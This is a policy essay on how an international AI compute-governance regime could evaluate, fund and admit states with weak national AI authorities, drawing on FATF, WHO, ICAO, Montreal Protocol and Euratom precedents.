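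The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Government experts carry out its evaluations as peer reviews (Rietbroek, 2022). They study a country's laws, visit the country, and draft a report for the member governments to debate and adopt. The country receives one set of marks for complying with 40 recommendations, mostly about laws and institutions, and another for achieving 11 results, such as convicting money launderers.

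Results receive one of four grades. Isle of Man GSC's *Financial Action Task Force Immediate Outcomes explained* notes that even the second lowest, "moderate", means a country needs major improvements.

The two sets of marks differ greatly. The trade site CoinGeek reports that FATF's 2022 review of all the evaluations since 2013 found that the share of countries with satisfactory laws and institutions had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%, while effectiveness stood at just 21%. According to AML Intelligence's *Majority of countries deficient in countering terrorist financing, FATF reports warns*, 69% of the jurisdictions assessed had serious weaknesses in investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing or securing convictions.

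*EUII Group Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026), by the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, likewise concludes that laws provide a framework but practice determines how well it works. The latest round of evaluations puts more emphasis on results. FATF (2025) announced the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October of that year.

Results are harder to judge than laws. A country may have few convictions because it has little crime or because its police are weak. Similarly, an AI authority may never have found an undeclared data centre because there are none or because it is bad at finding them. Peer reviewers have useful experience of running such systems, but they may be lenient because their own country will be reviewed later, or harsh on a rival.

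An AI regime could combine these methods. Members would score themselves every year, with an outside audit every two or three years and another whenever a state's compute doubled. The audit team could include officials from other members, but the inspectorate's permanent staff should decide the marks. Laws and results would be marked separately, so that a well-written statute could not make up for a lack of inspectors.

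### Did high health scores mean good performance in the pandemic?

At first, the health scores appeared to be a poor guide to how countries would fare against COVID-19. External evaluators had given the United States 82% and Bangladesh 46% in 2016, yet the United States later reported about four times as many deaths per person. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*, examined 96 countries and found that the scores were of little use in predicting COVID-19 deaths. Countries with higher scores reported more infections per person, even after the researchers adjusted for age and urbanisation.

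That last result may partly reflect competence, because a country with good laboratories finds more cases. Similarly, a state with an excellent AI authority would probably report more incidents than one with a poor authority, so a regime should not use low incident counts as evidence of safety.

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, discuss a study that avoided much of the counting problem by estimating excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times). After adjusting for age, the study found fewer deaths in countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking. The part of the index most strongly linked to deaths covered government effectiveness and public trust, not laboratories or emergency plans.

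The scores matched outcomes better for more familiar diseases. Lee and colleagues found fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia in countries with higher scores, and Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, note that earlier studies found a similar pattern for communicable diseases in general. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites research on 2010–2016 in which 10% higher scores were associated with 14–20% fewer cross-border disease incidents. These correlations don't establish that the capacities prevented deaths, because countries with good laboratories tend to have other advantages.

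Stoto and colleagues defend the scores as a way to find gaps. A country needs both laboratories and leaders who use them to handle an epidemic well, but countries can hardly hold one another accountable for good leadership. An AI authority could likewise pass an audit and then fail because a minister told it to leave an important investor alone.

Exercises can come closer to measuring performance. The WHO already uses simulation exercises alongside its scores. An AI inspectorate could secretly arrange for data-centre operators to leave some chips out of their reports to the national authority, then see whether the authority noticed. If the authority found nine of ten omissions, its true detection rate would probably be between 55% and almost 100%. If it found two, the range would be 3% to 56%. Ten exercises would therefore be barely enough to tell a good authority from a bad one. The inspectorate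 would also learn little about a government that was hiding chips itself.

### What a bad assessment costs

FATF may put countries with serious failings on its list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, usually called the grey list. A listed country commits to an action plan with deadlines. In June 2026, FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the list and removed Algeria and Namibia (FATF, 2026). That left 22 jurisdictions on it, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026).

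The list harms countries by making banks and investors more cautious, though it carries no fine. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP, or $3.8 billion for an economy of $50 billion. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) studied bank payment messages and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments but sent no fewer. Such estimates are uncertain because a country with weak controls often has other problems that deter investors.

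Countries work to get off the list. Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa left it in October 2025 after completing their action plans. But listing also hurts businesses and households that had no part in the government's failings, and the pressure is uneven. The United States has never been on the list, although in its 2016 evaluation it received the lowest possible mark for identifying the real owners of companies.

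### Certifying states and restricting trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes something similar for AI. An International AI Organization would certify states rather than companies, after checking both their laws and their ability to enforce them. To qualify, a state might have to license frontier models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data-centre operators would account for the chips they bought and report customers who trained frontier models.

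Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and might also stop exporting AI chips to them. This is a little like aviation, where the American regulator can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards.

Punishing a violator usually takes political effort, and each government would rather leave the job to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that every certified state already has them in law. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcement. They acknowledge that if one large market left, others could abandon the restrictions too.

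The export restrictions look more workable than the import restrictions. AI chips are physical and come from few suppliers, although smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of them. It would be much harder to tell whether a car or a medicine was partly designed with a model trained in an uncertified country, and software can cross a border without passing customs. If the United States stayed uncertified, few governments could realistically ban everything its companies had made with AI. The threat would therefore work best against small states, a fair criticism of the grey list as well.

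### Could developing states join cheaply?

Trager and colleagues say that developing states could join at low cost, especially if the international organisation monitored companies directly for states that asked it to. These states would not have to pay to build a technical agency, keep it up to date and protect its data. The home state would still provide legal penalties.

The savings in staff would matter, since aviation authorities find it hard to recruit and keep technical people. The small national authority described earlier has eight posts. The international body could take over the work of the two engineers, the two records analysts and perhaps the information security officer. The state would still need the director, the lawyer and the liaison officer, plus someone who could understand the inspectors' findings, so the total would fall to about four.

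ICAO gives a similar warning to states that delegate aviation oversight to a regional body or another country. They remain responsible, and they still need enough staff to deal with that body or country and use what it sends them.

A more serious difficulty is that the state would still have to resolve the problems inspectors find, and of the eight parts of the aviation audit, resolving known problems has the lowest average score. About 40% of states have no working procedure for imposing stronger measures, such as fines or suspensions, on airlines that do not correct faults. Foreign inspectors could find 3,000 undeclared chips in a country whose officials lacked the power or the will to switch them off. The country would also need a law that let the inspectors in.

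So the claim holds for technical work but not for enforcement. Joining would take little money and few staff, but a government would still have to be willing to act against a company that had invested a billion dollars in the country.

### Paying for national offices

The best-known precedent for funding national offices is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its Multilateral Fund, which richer countries finance, has paid for small ozone offices in more than 140 developing countries. These offices collect figures on imports and use, run a licensing system and report to the treaty's secretariat. The grants are modest, with a minimum that was $42,500 a year from 2015 and has since risen. A committee with equal numbers of developed and developing countries approves the grants, and a country must report what its office achieved before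 it gets more.

Many developing countries sent incomplete figures or none in the treaty's first years, but almost all of the 198 parties have reported annually in recent years. The money was probably important, but the treaty also put pressure on countries. From 1994, a developing country could lose its longer deadlines and its access to aid if it failed to report its baseline figures within a year of getting an approved programme and office. The treaty also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement the offices caused.

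Full reporting did not guarantee true figures. China had an ozone office and had received money from the Fund to close its plants making CFC-11, a banned gas. Yet between 2013 and 2017, monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected new CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, apparently caused by illegal producers rather than the government. AI has no equivalent of an air sample, so a fund for national AI offices would have to pay for checking reports as well as preparing them.

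Money may also be less of an obstacle in AI than it was for ozone. At $40,000 for a chip and its share of a server, 40,000 chips cost $1.6 billion. If a national authority cost $1 million a year, an annual fee on the chips' operators of about 0.06% of that $1.6 billion would cover it. The fee should go through the treasury so that operators cannot threaten to withhold the regulator's funding. International grants would do more good in countries that tranship chips or register the companies that buy them, because those countries have no data centres to charge.

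Grants work better when an audit has identified what is missing. After ICAO's 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz officials on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses, according to Trager and colleagues. NGM's *About the FATF* reports that FATF has begun a project for countries with low capacity.

### Sharing inspectors

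Countries can also share inspectors. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, inspectors from the European Commission check civil nuclear material throughout the EU, and operators send their accounts of this material directly to the Commission. The IAEA verifies the results and, to limit duplication, does some inspections jointly with the Commission.

Unlike the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose, Euratom can also punish companies. The Commission can warn them, withdraw their nuclear material or put them under outside administration for up to four months. It put a German fuel plant under administration in 1990, after uranium had left the site without proper records. A small EU country therefore does not have to enforce these rules alone.

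In 1991, after years of nuclear rivalry, Brazil and Argentina created a joint agency called ABACC. It has a small permanent staff and borrows inspectors from both governments. Brazilians inspect Argentine sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones, so each country sees the other's sites for itself. The IAEA also inspects both countries, which reassures others that the two are not covering for each other.

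Countries that share AI inspectors would need far fewer of them. Suppose ten neighbouring countries each have two data centres, and each site is inspected twice a year. If a visit takes two engineers five days, each country needs 40 engineer-days of inspection a year. Ten separate authorities would employ at least 20 engineers to cover 400 engineer-days of routine visits. A shared team of four or five could make the same visits and still have time for travel and follow-up.

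The shared team would need the right to enter sites in all ten countries. Euratom has that right because its members gave the Commission direct power over companies, and few regional organisations elsewhere have a similar power. Without the right of entry, the team could only advise ten national authorities, each of which would need its own law.

### What existing AI arrangements offer

The current arrangements offer practice and promises but no known fund for national authorities. NAAIMES members learn from one another through joint tests. This has helped Kenya, which KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* describes as the network's first and only African member. Countries outside the network can read its published guidance but cannot take part in the tests.

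The World AI Cooperation Organization may become more useful to poorer countries. China particularly emphasised helping developing countries build AI capacity when it proposed the organisation in 2025. AsiaOne reports that it will be based in Shanghai but mentions no budget or training programme. Help with using AI also may not include help with monitoring it.

The appeal that the President of Finland published in September 2026 asks governments and regional organisations to ensure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". It does not specify who would pay or which institute would do the work.

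ITU describes an initiative to link academic, company and national laboratories under a common protocol, and to add capacity where it is missing, so that a test done in Nairobi would count as much as one done in New York. This would help a small state's results gain acceptance abroad, but it would not give the state's inspectors legal powers.

### Three ways to admit a weak state

Suppose a country has two data centres, one with 30,000 H100s and one with 10,000, both owned by foreign cloud companies. The larger is big enough for the 96-day training run described earlier. The country has no frontier developer and no law on AI chips, and three officials in its telecoms ministry handle AI alongside other subjects.

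A regime with strict entry tests would keep this country out until it had passed a law, set up an authority, registered its chips and satisfied an audit, which might take three years. Membership would then show that a country had met these requirements, and the wish to join might speed up the work. But the 40,000 chips would keep running in the meantime, and the country would have no duty to admit inspectors or warn anyone of an incident. If the cloud companies came from member states, their home governments could require them to report on their foreign sites.

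With open entry, the country could join at once, and its duties would grow with its compute. A state with fewer than 100 H100s might need only a short law and a named official. A state with more would have to register its chips and accept visits. A state with any site above 10,000 H100s would also have to identify large customers, staff a contact point day and night, and take part in exercises. This approach would spare most countries unnecessary work, but this country's larger site would put it in the top group on its first day, when it would have three part-time officials to do the job.

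Under regional membership, the country would join through a body that inspected data centres for several neighbours. If the body already existed, the country would get experienced engineers quickly, but setting one up could take longer than training the country's own staff. A regional team might also be reluctant to embarrass the government that hosted or paid for it. If the team inspected badly, every country that relied on it would be poorly monitored.

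| Design | The country's position in the first year | What other members could rely on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict entry tests | Outside, preparing its law | Their own satellites, trade records and cloud companies | A violator uses the chips before the country qualifies |
| Duties that grow with compute | Inside, with duties it cannot yet perform | Access for inspectors, if the law is ready | Others treat its declarations as reliable |
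| Regional membership | Inside, if a regional body exists | The regional team's inspections | One weak team covers many countries |

### Exclusion or false assurance

Whether to exclude this country or admit it depends largely on whether other members keep watching it afterwards. In the earlier example, a weak authority would detect a forbidden training run with a probability of 0.2, and outsiders' satellites and trade records would independently reveal half of such runs. If the regime excludes the country and other members keep watching it, the chance of detection is 0.5. If the regime admits it and they keep watching, the chance rises to 0.6. If they admit it, assume all is well and stop watching, the chance falls to 0.2.

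Admission is therefore the best option only if members are honest about the country's weakness. Otherwise it is the worst, because a government that wrongly believed the country's authority was good would be far more reassured by a year without reported problems than the evidence justified.

The regime could admit this country as a provisional member as soon as it passed a short law giving the regime's own inspectors access to both of its data centres. The regime would publish separate marks for the country's laws and its results, and would not count its declarations as verified until the inspectors had checked them. Other members could replace its broken AI chips but would sell it no additional ones until it passed a full audit. Its existing data centres would keep working, so it would lose little by joining, and it would have a strong reason to improve if it wanted a third data centre.

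Provisional membership could easily become permanent. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, still has members that have not reported an implementing law. A two-year deadline would help. Provisional members would get free training until then, and any that still fell short would get no more replacement chips. The companies that own the two data centres would object to losing their replacements, but their home governments, probably among the regime's most powerful members, would have to enforce the deadline anyway.
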